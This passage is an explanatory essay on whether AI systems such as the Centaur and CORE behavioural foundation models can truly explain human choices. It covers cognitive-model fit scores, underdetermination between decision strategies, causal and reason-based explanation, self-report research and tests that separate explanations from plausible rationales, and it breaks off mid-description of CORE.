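# Can AI systems produce valid explanations of human behaviour and cognition?

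## What it means to explain behaviour

Explaining behaviour means identifying what produced it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what an explanation must contain. Some judge it by how well it predicts, others by whether it identifies a cause, and others by whether it makes sense of the act from the person's own point of view. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce accounts of human behaviour too, and whether these count as explanations depends partly on which standard one uses.

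Machine-made accounts of behaviour come in four forms. Suppose a shopper uses expert ratings to choose between two products, A and B, and picks A. One system predicts her choice, giving, say, a 78 per cent chance of A. Another writes a short program that processes the ratings in some order and returns a choice. A chatbot states a reason, such as that she trusted the most reliable expert. Finally, a researcher who looks inside a neural network that predicts such choices may find a feature, which is a pattern of internal activity that recurs under particular conditions, and label it "the experts disagree". That label describes the network, and it applies to the shopper only if she and the network work alike in that respect.

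*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A rationale is a stated reason, whether or not it reflects what produced the choice. A system could predict people's choices well and give persuasive rationales for them, but might still be wrong about why people chose as they did. Wang also proposes standards for crediting a system with explanation.

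### Cognitive models and their scores

Of the four forms, the program is closest to what psychologists themselves have traditionally offered. A cognitive model is a formal account that maps what a person sees and has experienced to the probability of each response, through steps meant to stand for mental processes. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe such models as "algorithmic hypotheses" about how behaviour comes about. One of their examples concerns a player who chooses repeatedly between slot machines. The player keeps a running value for each machine and, after each pull, moves that value a fixed fraction of the way towards the payout:

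new value = old value + α × (payout − old value)

The fraction α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, if a machine's value starts at 0 and the machine pays out 1 twice in a row, its value rises to 0.1 and then to 0.19. Under a second rule, the chance of picking a machine is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strictly the player follows the values. At β = 0 the player picks at random. Researchers then look for the α and β that best fit a given person's choices.

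Several scores measure the fit. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all choices, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person made. Higher values mean a better fit. For ten observed choices, a model that assigned each a probability of 0.8 scores −2.2, and one that assigned each 0.5, as in a coin flip, scores −6.9. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between predicted and observed values, such as the proportion of people who choose B. R² is the share of the variation in responses that the model accounts for.

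All three look too good when researchers compute them on the same responses they used to fit the model. Wilson and Collins give an extreme case, a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person chose. It fits perfectly but predicts nothing about any other situation. Researchers usually address this by testing the model on held-out data, which are responses reserved for testing.

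Even on held-out data a raw score means little alone, because people are inconsistent. An accuracy of 55 per cent would be superb for the next movement of a share price and dreadful for the next movement of the Earth, as Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how inconsistent the human data are. Fudenberg and colleagues build a closely related idea into a measure they call completeness:

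completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error comes from a lookup table, which stores the best single prediction for each distinct stimulus. This works only when there are many responses per stimulus. On this measure, cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people value gambles, was 95 per cent complete despite a mean squared error of 67.38, which looks large on its own. The best model tested for how people make up "random" sequences was only 24 per cent complete. R² would not have shown how complete either model was, because an existing model's R² does not indicate the best achievable R².

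When people disagree, researchers often estimate the ceiling as a range. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), the upper bound is how well the average of all participants' rankings predicts each participant's own, and the lower bound is the same measure with that participant left out of the average. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), there are no statistical grounds to reject a model that is not significantly below the ceiling. But *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) reports that common estimators put the ceiling for brain recordings too low, which would make a model look closer to the ceiling than it is.

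A more basic limit is that a model can score highly on completeness without explaining behaviour. The lookup table reaches 100 per cent by construction, yet it contains no account of how anyone chose. A very flexible model may also score close to 100 per cent because it could have fitted almost anything. For this reason, *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure from later work by Fudenberg and colleagues. The better a model can imitate a wide range of artificial response patterns, the less restrictive it is. High completeness is more impressive in a restrictive model, but it still shows only how well the model fits the data.

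### Three strategies for one choice

The shopper's problem shows how much we can learn from fit. Four experts rate each product 1 (good) or 0 (not good). An expert's validity is the probability that their rating points to the better product, and the four validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of this kind and three old strategies for it.

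Someone who uses take-the-best goes through the experts from the most valid down, stops at the first one who rates the products differently, and follows that expert. Tallying means counting the favourable ratings and ignoring the validities. The weighted sum adds up the validities of the experts who favour each product. (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) credits take-the-best to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's work of 1996 and cites Dawes, 1979, for tallying.) Two pairs of products are enough to tell the three apart:

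| Ratings, in order of expert validity | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1: A = (1,0,0,0), B = (0,1,1,0) | A | B (1 against 2) | B (0.9 against 1.5) |
| Pair 2: A = (1,1,0,0), B = (0,0,1,1) | A | No preference (2 against 2) | A (1.7 against 1.3) |

A shopper who keeps choosing B on pair 1 is not using take-the-best, but she could be tallying or weighing. If she keeps choosing A on pair 2, she is not tallying, but she could be using take-the-best or weighing. The two pairs together distinguish all three strategies, provided she sees each pair several times, since a tallier who guesses on pair 2 will pick A about half the time.

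This is underdetermination, where several different mechanisms fit the same data equally well. More data of the same kind does not resolve it. Testing a thousand shoppers on pair 1 would leave tallying and the weighted sum exactly tied, and so would a held-out test of further choices on pair 1. Real cases have more candidate mechanisms. Wang notes that a pattern of risky choices may fit sensitivity to expected value, risk aversion, loss aversion, attention, simple heuristics, noise, or some mixture of these.

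The two pairs also leave some questions about the shopper open. Jagadish and colleagues use a Bayesian rule as a benchmark of good performance. It gives each expert a weight of log(v/(1−v)), where v is the validity, so the weights are about 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The rule slightly favours B on pair 1 (2.23 against 2.20) and strongly favours A on pair 2 (3.58 against 1.25). The weighted sum yields the same choices, but if people waver more when the options are close, the two rules differ in how consistent those choices should be. The weighted sum predicts steadier choices on pair 1, where its gap is 0.6, than on pair 2, where it is 0.4. The Bayesian rule predicts the reverse, with choices on pair 1 split almost evenly. A researcher who records only the majority choice therefore loses the evidence that would distinguish the two rules. Some single formulas, such as one that raises the validities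 to an adjustable power, can also mimic all three of the original strategies.

The choice of experiment therefore determines what the data can show. Jagadish and colleagues forbid designs in which all experts have equal validity, because tallying and the weighted sum then lead to identical behaviour. In 2006, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig introduced the priority heuristic, a simple rule for choosing between gambles, and compared it with prospect theory, but the two made the same prediction on 89 per cent of the tasks. When Glöckner and Betsch used more tasks on which the predictions differed, the heuristic did much worse. Wilson and Collins advise researchers to simulate every candidate model on the planned experiment before running it, and to look for a better design if the simulated behaviour does not differ qualitatively. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a model's completeness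 score can also change when the experimenter picks different tasks.

### Levels, causes and reasons

Two accounts of the shopper may also differ without competing. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that one can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why a given answer is the right one. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery that carries them out. "She is estimating quality from fallible testimony" is a computational account. Take-the-best, tallying and the weighted sum are rival algorithms, and an account of her neurons would describe the implementation. Settling one level leaves much of the next open, since many algorithms can solve the same problem and many kinds of machinery can run the same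 algorithm. A neural network that predicts human choices well may therefore solve the same problem as a person, with the same typical answers, by quite different steps.

Marr's levels can be used to sort explanations, but not to determine what makes one true. A common answer is that a true explanation correctly identifies causes. Manipulability theories treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008). In the philosopher James Woodward's version, a factor is, roughly, a cause of an outcome if the outcome would change under some intervention that changes the factor and affects the outcome only through it.

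Each strategy for the shopper implies claims of this sort. Suppose the third expert withdraws the good rating for B in pair 1, so that B becomes (0,1,0,0). A shopper who uses take-the-best still picks A. One who tallies goes from choosing B to having no preference. One who uses the weighted sum switches from B to A, because A's score of 0.9 now beats B's 0.8.

A model can predict behaviour accurately without capturing why people behave as they do. Suppose that the product the best expert favours is always on the left of the screen, and that all shoppers follow that expert. A model that has learned "people pick the left-hand product" will predict held-out choices from this data set perfectly, but it will fail if the sides are swapped. Testing on held-out data can show that a model has been tuned to noise, but not that it relies on a pattern that holds throughout the experiment and has nothing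 to do with why people chose.

People ordinarily explain one another's behaviour differently, by giving reasons. They might say that she picked A because she wanted the better product and believed that the first expert knew best. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the standard reference on such explanations, Donald Davidson called this combination of a belief and a desire a primary reason. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The man has a reason for turning on the light but none for alerting the prowler, although he does both with one movement of the hand.

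Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by showing how it fits a larger pattern of rational behaviour, and that this is separate from finding the action's causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how Davidson kept much of this view but rejected the separation of reasons from causes. His main objection was that someone can have a reason for an act, perform the act, and still have done it for some other reason. Our shopper may trust the first expert and also be fond of the firm that makes A. Either reason would justify her choice and fit the pattern of a sensible person. Davidson argued that "because" can pick out the reason that moved her only if that reason is also a cause.

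He later conceded that causing the act is not enough. A climber may want to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, realise that letting go would do it, and be so unnerved by the thought that his grip slips. The belief and the desire caused the movement, yet he did not let go for that reason. Philosophers still argue over what the right kind of causal route is. The earlier point matters most for judging machine-made rationales, since a stated reason can be an excellent justification and a false explanation. A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. For example, "She trusted the first expert most" fits both take-the-best and the weighted sum.

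### One person, a group or a population

An explanation may concern one person, a group or a whole population, and the same data can support quite different explanations at each scale. Wang says an explanation can be about population structure, such as hidden types of decision-maker.

Suppose 50 of 100 shoppers use take-the-best and the other 50 use the weighted sum. On pair 1 they split evenly, and on pair 2 everyone picks A. A model of "the average shopper" would describe her as undecided on pair 1, although no individual shopper is. Pooled percentages cannot distinguish this mixed population from one in which every shopper switches between the two strategies at random. Showing each person pair 1 several times can, because each shopper in the mixed population will choose consistently. If the members of a group interact, as in a committee, a model of the group needs both each member's strategy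 and the rule by which they combine their views. *As One and Many* discusses this relation between models of individuals and models of the groups they form.

What counts as noise also depends on the scale. In the face-similarity work, every model made the same predictions for all participants who saw the same faces, so differences between people lowered the ceiling. For someone modelling individuals, those differences are part of what needs explaining. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* describes a similar effect in brain data, where counting only the signals that most subjects share would lower the true ceiling. With the 100 shoppers, a model that must make the same prediction for everyone can get at most 50 per cent of choices right on pair 1, whereas one that uses each shopper's strategy gets every choice right.

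## How to tell an explanation from a plausible story

The three claims that Wang distinguishes need different kinds of evidence. Decision prediction is the claim that a model captures patterns in what people choose. Accuracy on held-out data supports it, as does good calibration, which means, for example, that people pick an option about 80 per cent of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.8. Rationale generation is the claim that a system writes coherent and plausible accounts of choices, and the evidence is how readers or experts rate them. Decision explanation is the claim that an account tracks whatever produced or shaped the decision. It needs evidence that ties the account to something specific about the person or their situation, and evidence that a system without that link would have done worse.

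Wang also places useful hypotheses between rationales and explanations. A system that suggests a mechanism worth testing has produced such a hypothesis, even if nobody has tested it yet.

### What a claim of explanation has to include

Wang requires researchers to name the explanatory target, rule out weaker systems that would pass the same test, use evidence suited to the target, and limit the claim to what the evidence covers.

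The explanatory target is the particular thing an explanation claims to identify. Wang lists six kinds:

- a preference or parameter, such as how strongly someone dislikes losses
- a rule or strategy, such as take-the-best
- a use of information, such as which experts' ratings the shopper attended to
- a process, such as the order in which she looked at the ratings
- a cause in the situation, such as time pressure or the wording of an offer
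- the structure of a population, such as hidden types of shopper

If nobody names the target in advance, a rationale that mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms will seem right whichever of them turns out to matter. An explanation can have several targets, but Wang wants researchers to say whether the targets are rivals, joint contributors, steps in one process or differences between people.

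The target also determines what counts as good evidence. Eye movements can help test a claim about attention in a visual choice, but they are no use to someone studying policy decisions from an archive. Where laboratory measures are impossible, Wang suggests natural experiments, data that follow people over time, or negative controls, which are cases where the explanation predicts no effect. Observational data alone will often support only a hypothesis.

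Evidence for an explanation is limited to the task, population and level of analysis that were tested. If an AI system's account matches one strategy in one gambling task, that does not show that the system can explain moral judgements or negotiations.

Wang deliberately sets no numerical threshold, so two researchers could accept all four requirements and still disagree about whether a given study meets them. The requirements also apply to explanations that people propose. The priority heuristic, for example, would have had difficulty meeting the second requirement when its inventors first tested it, because their tasks rarely distinguished its predictions from those of prospect theory.

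### Weaker systems that pass the same tests

The second requirement depends on knowing what the weaker systems might be. Wang names five, and all of them can do well on common evaluations:

| Weaker system | What it would do with the shopper | What it can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor only | Gives a 78 per cent chance of A and no reason | Tests of accuracy on held-out choices |
| Predictor plus narrator | Predicts A, then writes a reason for choosing A | Tests of accuracy and ratings of plausibility |
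| Narrator told the outcome | Learns that she chose A, then writes a reason | Ratings of plausibility |
| Textbook retriever | Recognises the task and repeats the standard account of it | Checks for consistency with theory, and any well-known experimental result |
| Text tuned to please judges | Produces whichever reason raters tend to prefer | Ratings by people or by other models |

A study does not have to rule out all five. Wang asks researchers to identify the ones their own design leaves open. For instance, if the system never sees the outcome, the study does not have to rule out a narrator who was told the outcome. Textbook retrieval is a particular problem with large language models, because their training text probably includes many of the classic experiments and their accepted explanations.

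### Auditing a claim about losses

To show how the requirements work together, Wang uses the example of a typical study in which a language model predicts people's choices between gambles and writes rationales that mention loss aversion, risk or expected value. The example comes from work that trained a model's reasoning on human choices. Accurate predictions on held-out gambles show that the model can predict choices. Coherent rationales show that it can generate rationales, and perhaps that it can suggest hypotheses. But neither result shows which of the mechanisms that fit such choices produced them.

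If the researchers choose sensitivity to losses as their target, they need choices for which its predictions differ from those of rival explanations. Wang suggests changing the reference point, the amount from which a person counts gains and losses. For example, in version 1, a participant receives £100 and may then refuse or accept a coin flip that wins £110 or loses £100. In version 2, the participant chooses between a certain £100 and a coin flip for £210 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both versions.

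| Account of the participant | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares expected values | Accepts (£105 against £100) | Accepts (£105 against £100) |
| Dislikes risk, valuing each final amount at its square root | Refuses (7.2 against 10) | Refuses (7.2 against 10) |
| Counts losses double | Refuses (55 − 100 = −45) | Accepts (£105 against £100, with no losses) |

A participant who reliably switches between versions is following neither of the first two accounts. One who refuses both times is harder to interpret, because someone who counts losses double might refuse version 2 if they think of the certain £100 as already theirs and ending up with nothing as a loss. The test therefore depends on an assumption about the reference point as well as on the target.

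The next step is to ask which weaker systems would produce the same results. A system that is told the outcome can write "she was afraid of losing" after any refusal. A system that only retrieves textbook findings might even predict the switch, because psychologists have known about such effects for decades. To detect this kind of retrieval, researchers could simulate an agent that gives losses half as much weight as gains, so it accepts a coin flip that wins £60 or loses £100. A system that describes this agent as averse to losses is repeating the textbook. Wang also suggests measuring separately how much attention people pay to gains and to losses.

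If the account passes all these tests, the researchers can claim that they have explained choices driven by sensitivity to losses in that setting, but not that language models explain decisions in general.

### What the main tests can rule out

An intervention changes the supposed cause to test whether behaviour changes as the account predicts. This can expose a model that relies on a coincidence, like the one that had learned to predict the left-hand product. However, it cannot distinguish between accounts that predict the same change, and a single manipulation may alter several things at once. For example, if an expert withdraws a rating, the shopper might recalculate, but she might also start to distrust the website.

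Process data are evidence about how someone reached a response. For example, a website could hide each expert's rating until the shopper clicks on it. On both of the earlier pairs, the most valid expert favours A over B, so someone using take-the-best can stop after looking at that expert's ratings. Tallying and the weighted sum both require the ratings of all four experts. If the shopper chooses after looking at only one expert's ratings, she is neither tallying nor weighing. If she looks at all four experts' ratings, she has not followed take-the-best's stopping rule, but her clicks cannot show whether she was tallying or weighing. She may also have looked at ratings that she then ignored.

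Researchers can test a rationale by telling the system that the shopper chose B when she actually chose A, and asking why. If its reasons for the false choice are as detailed and convincing as its reasons for the true one, then detail and persuasiveness are not evidence that it has identified why she chose A. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a system might give hesitant reasons for B just by predicting that B was unlikely.

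A related method is to edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its prediction changes. This can show whether the model uses that reasoning, which is one part of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the output. But as Wang points out, an explanation that is faithful to how the model reached its prediction can still be wrong about how the person reached her decision.

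In model recovery, researchers simulate data from a known model and check whether their method identifies that model. No method will if the experiment cannot distinguish the candidates, as pair 1 cannot distinguish tallying from the weighted sum. Recovery can show that a method would find the right model if it were among the candidates, but not that the candidates include the strategies people really use. Simulated agents that follow odd rules also help detect systems that repeat textbook explanations or write text tuned to please judges, because the right answer is neither familiar nor especially plausible.

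### How well people explain their own choices

The shopper's own account of why she chose A may be wrong. Psychologists have tested such self-reports for decades, and the most influential evidence against them comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

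In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, preferring explanations such as "Tide is the best-known detergent".

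Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out why they acted by applying shared theories about what usually causes what, rather than by looking inward, even when their answer is correct. In a study that strongly supports this, people read a passage from a novel with or without some of its descriptions. The descriptions made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but most people who had read them said they had increased it, and people who had not read them predicted much the same effect.

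The researchers admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not show how often people are wrong in general. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper could correctly report that one pair seemed better made without knowing that its position had made it seem so.

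Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, in effect ran a swapped-outcome test on people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials (13 per cent), and on no more than 26 per cent when every later sign of detection was counted.

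Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the reasons given for swapped faces as emotional, specific and certain as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those reasons could not have produced the original choice. Others mentioned features of the face they had originally picked. The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, and that the quality of an explanation is little help in spotting when they do. It does not show that their reasons for real choices were false.

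In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can reliably report information they are attending to, especially if they say it aloud as they go. Reports are less trustworthy when people have to filter their thoughts, remember them much later or summarise many trials. People who are asked about something they never attended to have to infer an answer. This would explain the stocking study, since shoppers were probably thinking about the stockings and not about their position.

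A specific report is also better evidence than a general one. Someone who merely agrees that they solved a problem by breaking it into subgoals might be guessing. But if they immediately name subgoals that fit both the problem and the other evidence about how they solved it, they are more likely to be remembering them.

More recent work has found that people know a good deal about some of their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which simplifying strategies they had used. The researchers compared these reports with cognitive models fitted to each person's choices. They had first checked on simulated decision-makers that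 the fitting recovered the right weights and strategies.

The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants identified their whole method correctly, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Around half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still fairly high (0.75 and 0.82) when these participants were excluded. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used a weighted sum, but only 40 per cent of these participants did, so the earlier work may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

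Morris and colleagues tested whether people were just applying shared theories to their own behaviour by showing each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, the observers should have done as well as the participants. The observers' correlations were lower, at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. This suggests that people have information about their own choices that outsiders lack, though Morris and colleagues accept that this information might come from memories or beliefs about themselves rather than direct introspection.

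These results do not extend to every kind of choice. The attributes were laid out in a table, which may have made their influence easier to notice, and the "true" weights are estimates from a model. A student thesis by Farber (2026) reports much poorer self-knowledge about food choices. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 people correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11 per cent expected from picking one of the nine attributes at random. But Farber's participants made only 27 choices each, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that measuring one person's weights accurately requires a large number of choices, such as the 100 they used. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from poor estimates of people's weights.

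### The dispute over prediction and explanation

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in "Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology" (2017) that psychologists' focus on causes had produced elaborate theories with little ability to predict behaviour, and that more attention to prediction would eventually lead to better understanding. Their criticism is fair for any theory that has only been shown to fit the data used to build it. Wang does not dispute it either, provided that nobody calls a successful prediction an explanation.

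Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler explained the problem with relabelling in "How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?" (2000). A theory's good fit to data is persuasive only if the theory could have failed. Readers need to know which results the theory rules out, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether those results were ever likely.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, apply similar reasoning to Centaur, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on human responses from 160 experiments. They point out that no serious theory of memory would allow memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern if it were in the data. They also ask whether a bad prediction would be the fault of the training data, the fine-tuning, the architecture or one of the model's 70 billion parameters. This is a strong objection to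 treating the architecture as a theory of the mind, but it is weaker against the trained model, which gives definite probabilities and can be wrong about a new experiment.

Orr and colleagues go further and say that a theory of cognition must by definition contain mechanisms. The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more permissive. In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022), she argues that a model with opaque workings can still provide understanding if enough evidence links it to the phenomenon. In her view, uncertainty about that link is the main limit on understanding.

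These positions are easier to reconcile once it is clear what is being explained. If an opaque model correctly predicted how shoppers respond each time researchers change the ratings, the layout or the time limit, researchers could use it to find out which features of the situation affect choices. That would be a real but limited explanation. It would not show whether shoppers tally or weigh, because the model might reach the same predictions by other steps. Much of the evidence that Wang asks for also consists of predictions, but about cases where rival accounts disagree.

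A different objection is that explanation is whatever helps the listener. Tim Miller's review "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence" (2019) emphasises that people explain things to one another, usually by picking out a few causes that answer a question such as "why A rather than B?". Wang accepts this as an account of explanations for users, but says that decision explanation is a stronger scientific claim. Even for users, though, an explanation often has to be true to be useful. To predict how the shopper would react if an expert withdrew a rating, a shop needs to know which strategy she uses. "She trusted the best expert" might satisfy the shop's manager but, if false, lead to the wrong decision.

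Finally, some argue that it is unfair to demand so much of machines when people's explanations of themselves are no better. Wang replies that unreliable human reports are a reason to check both kinds of explanation. In the study by Morris and colleagues, moreover, people described their own choices better than paid observers could. A language model that explains a stranger's choice has at most the observers' evidence, so it is fairer to compare the model with them than with the person who chose. Because the observers did much better with homes than with films, the model's rationales would have to beat their accuracy on the same choices to show that it had found something a careful stranger would miss.

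## Language models trained to predict human choices

Behavioural foundation models are large pretrained models fine-tuned on data from many human experiments to predict responses across tasks. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and a large group of collaborators published in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. For each choice, Centaur gives the probability of every possible response but no reason. Few critics deny that it predicts well on tasks like those in its training data, but critics and developers disagree about whether this makes it a model of how people think.

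### Building Centaur

The developers first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with publicly available data on every trial. It covers more than 60,000 people and over 10 million choices, in tasks that include gambles, memory tests, category learning and choosing between slot machines. They turned each participant's session into text containing the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and any feedback. A transcript of our shopper's session would list the experts' ratings for A and B, record that she pressed the key for A, and go on to the next pair.

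They then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They left those parameters unchanged and added low-rank adapters, which are small trainable corrections to each layer. If a layer normally multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets the size of the correction. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which are narrow matrices. In Centaur they have rank 8, so the correction has to pass through just eight numbers. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million entries, but L₁ and L₂ have only 131,072 between them.

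The training penalty for each human response was its negative log-likelihood. If Centaur gave the key the person pressed a probability of 0.8, the penalty was 0.22; if it gave that key a probability of 0.1, the penalty was 2.30. The rest of the transcript carried no penalty, so Centaur learned to predict what people do but not what the experimenter shows them next. The developers trained it on the data only once because longer training led to overfitting.

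Averaged over held-out choices, this penalty is also the usual score for such models. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur predicted the choices of participants kept out of training better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. Psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each person separately, but here each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for everyone. Centaur also has one set of parameters, but it receives a person's earlier choices as input before predicting the next one, so it can adapt to that person.

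Centaur's developers analysed its predictions in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Centaur scored well above the estimated noise ceiling in both, but the estimate ignored patterns across a person's sequence of choices, which Centaur could use. When the developers hid a person's earlier responses from it, Centaur only matched the cognitive models, at about half the estimated ceiling. Its advantage in these experiments therefore seems to have come from information about the individual's previous choices, not from a better account of how people in general weigh the options.

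The developers also changed the cover story of the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens, each of which hands over treasure with a probability that drifts during the game. The new version replaced the rockets with magic carpets but kept the same structure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.51 for Centaur, 0.61 for a cognitive model and 0.63 for the original Llama. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.60, 0.54 and 0.53 for the choice the person made.

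The cognitive model was at a disadvantage here too, because the developers had taken its parameters from people who played the rocket version. A simplified model, with parameters fitted to two-step data and tested on new participants, scores about 0.59, which narrows Centaur's lead by less than half.

The developers tested Centaur on a change in structure, using a slot-machine task with three options, and on a new domain, using a logical reasoning task. They report that it generalised to both, although they had no cognitive model to compare it with for logical reasoning. Centaur significantly outperformed Llama in five of six further experiments outside Psych-101, which included moral dilemmas and economic games. The exception was a task with long sequences of decisions. On a separate benchmark of ten behavioural measures, such as risk taking and how far people plan ahead, Centaur was closer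 to people than Llama was on every measure, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

Two later studies support the claim that some of this learning transfers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. On tasks that were not in Centaur's training data, fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which people worked out what computer code would do, rated how readable it was or looked for errors. Centaur matched the human responses better than Llama did, although nothing in Psych-101 resembles reading code. Neither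 result shows that Centaur would predict behaviour on a new task better than a theory designed for that task.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole session

A model can predict each next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 55 trials and then another for 45, so that they repeat their previous choice on 98 of 99 occasions. A model that always gives a repeat a probability of 98/99 would assign their choices a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 0.95. But its predictions don't depend on winnings, so if it played by itself, it would be no more likely to leave a machine that had stopped paying than one that still paid.

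*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a repetition model of this kind to explain the problem, then tested Centaur on both prediction and simulation. For prediction, Centaur received the real choices made so far. For simulation, it received its own previous choices and the rewards they had earned.

In their reversal task, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 trials the two swapped. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted only weakly to the swap when it played by itself. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama reversed more clearly. The result shows that a model can be better at predicting choices but worse at simulating them. It does not measure how far Centaur is from human players, because the choices both models had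 to predict came from a simulated learner. People normally switch within several trials, though, so the runs that never switched were clearly unlike human play.

The second test, the horizon task, used human data. Players make four instructed choices between two slot machines, followed by either one or six free choices. They try the worse-looking machine more often when they have six free choices than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as a specialised model, but its simulated players did not show this effect, nor did they improve over the six choices as people do.

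The third was a card-sorting test in which people have to discover a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A specialised model did better at both prediction and simulation, but it had the advantage of being fitted to data from other people doing the same test, and Centaur had not been trained on that test.

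Centaur sometimes avoids this failure. When its developers had it play the two-step task by itself, it reproduced the range of human behaviour, from players who plan using the rockets' usual destinations to players who just repeat whatever was rewarded.

Bowers and colleagues make the broader criticism that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning tests of whether it reproduces the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. They found that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions, which they attribute to its lack of basic human limits. For example, people can hold only about three or four items in working memory, whereas Centaur has access to its whole transcript. They also argue that even if a model passed such tests, psychologists might learn nothing from it about why people behave as they do.

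### A successor with psychological parts

A newer model from the same group partly addresses these criticisms. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE ("contextual retrieval and encoding") from established psychological ideas and tested it by simulation as well as prediction.

CORE reads the same kind of transcript, converted into speech sounds. Each sound becomes a list of numbers, x, from which the model computes a key k (a kind of address in memory), a learning rate β and a forgetting factor α. Its memory is a table of numbers, H, which changes at each step:

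new H = old H × diag(α) + diag(β) × v × kᵀ

Here v is the prediction error, the difference between x and what the faded memory returns for the key k. If nothing fades, looking up the same key immediately afterwards gives

new recall = old recall + β × (x − old recall)

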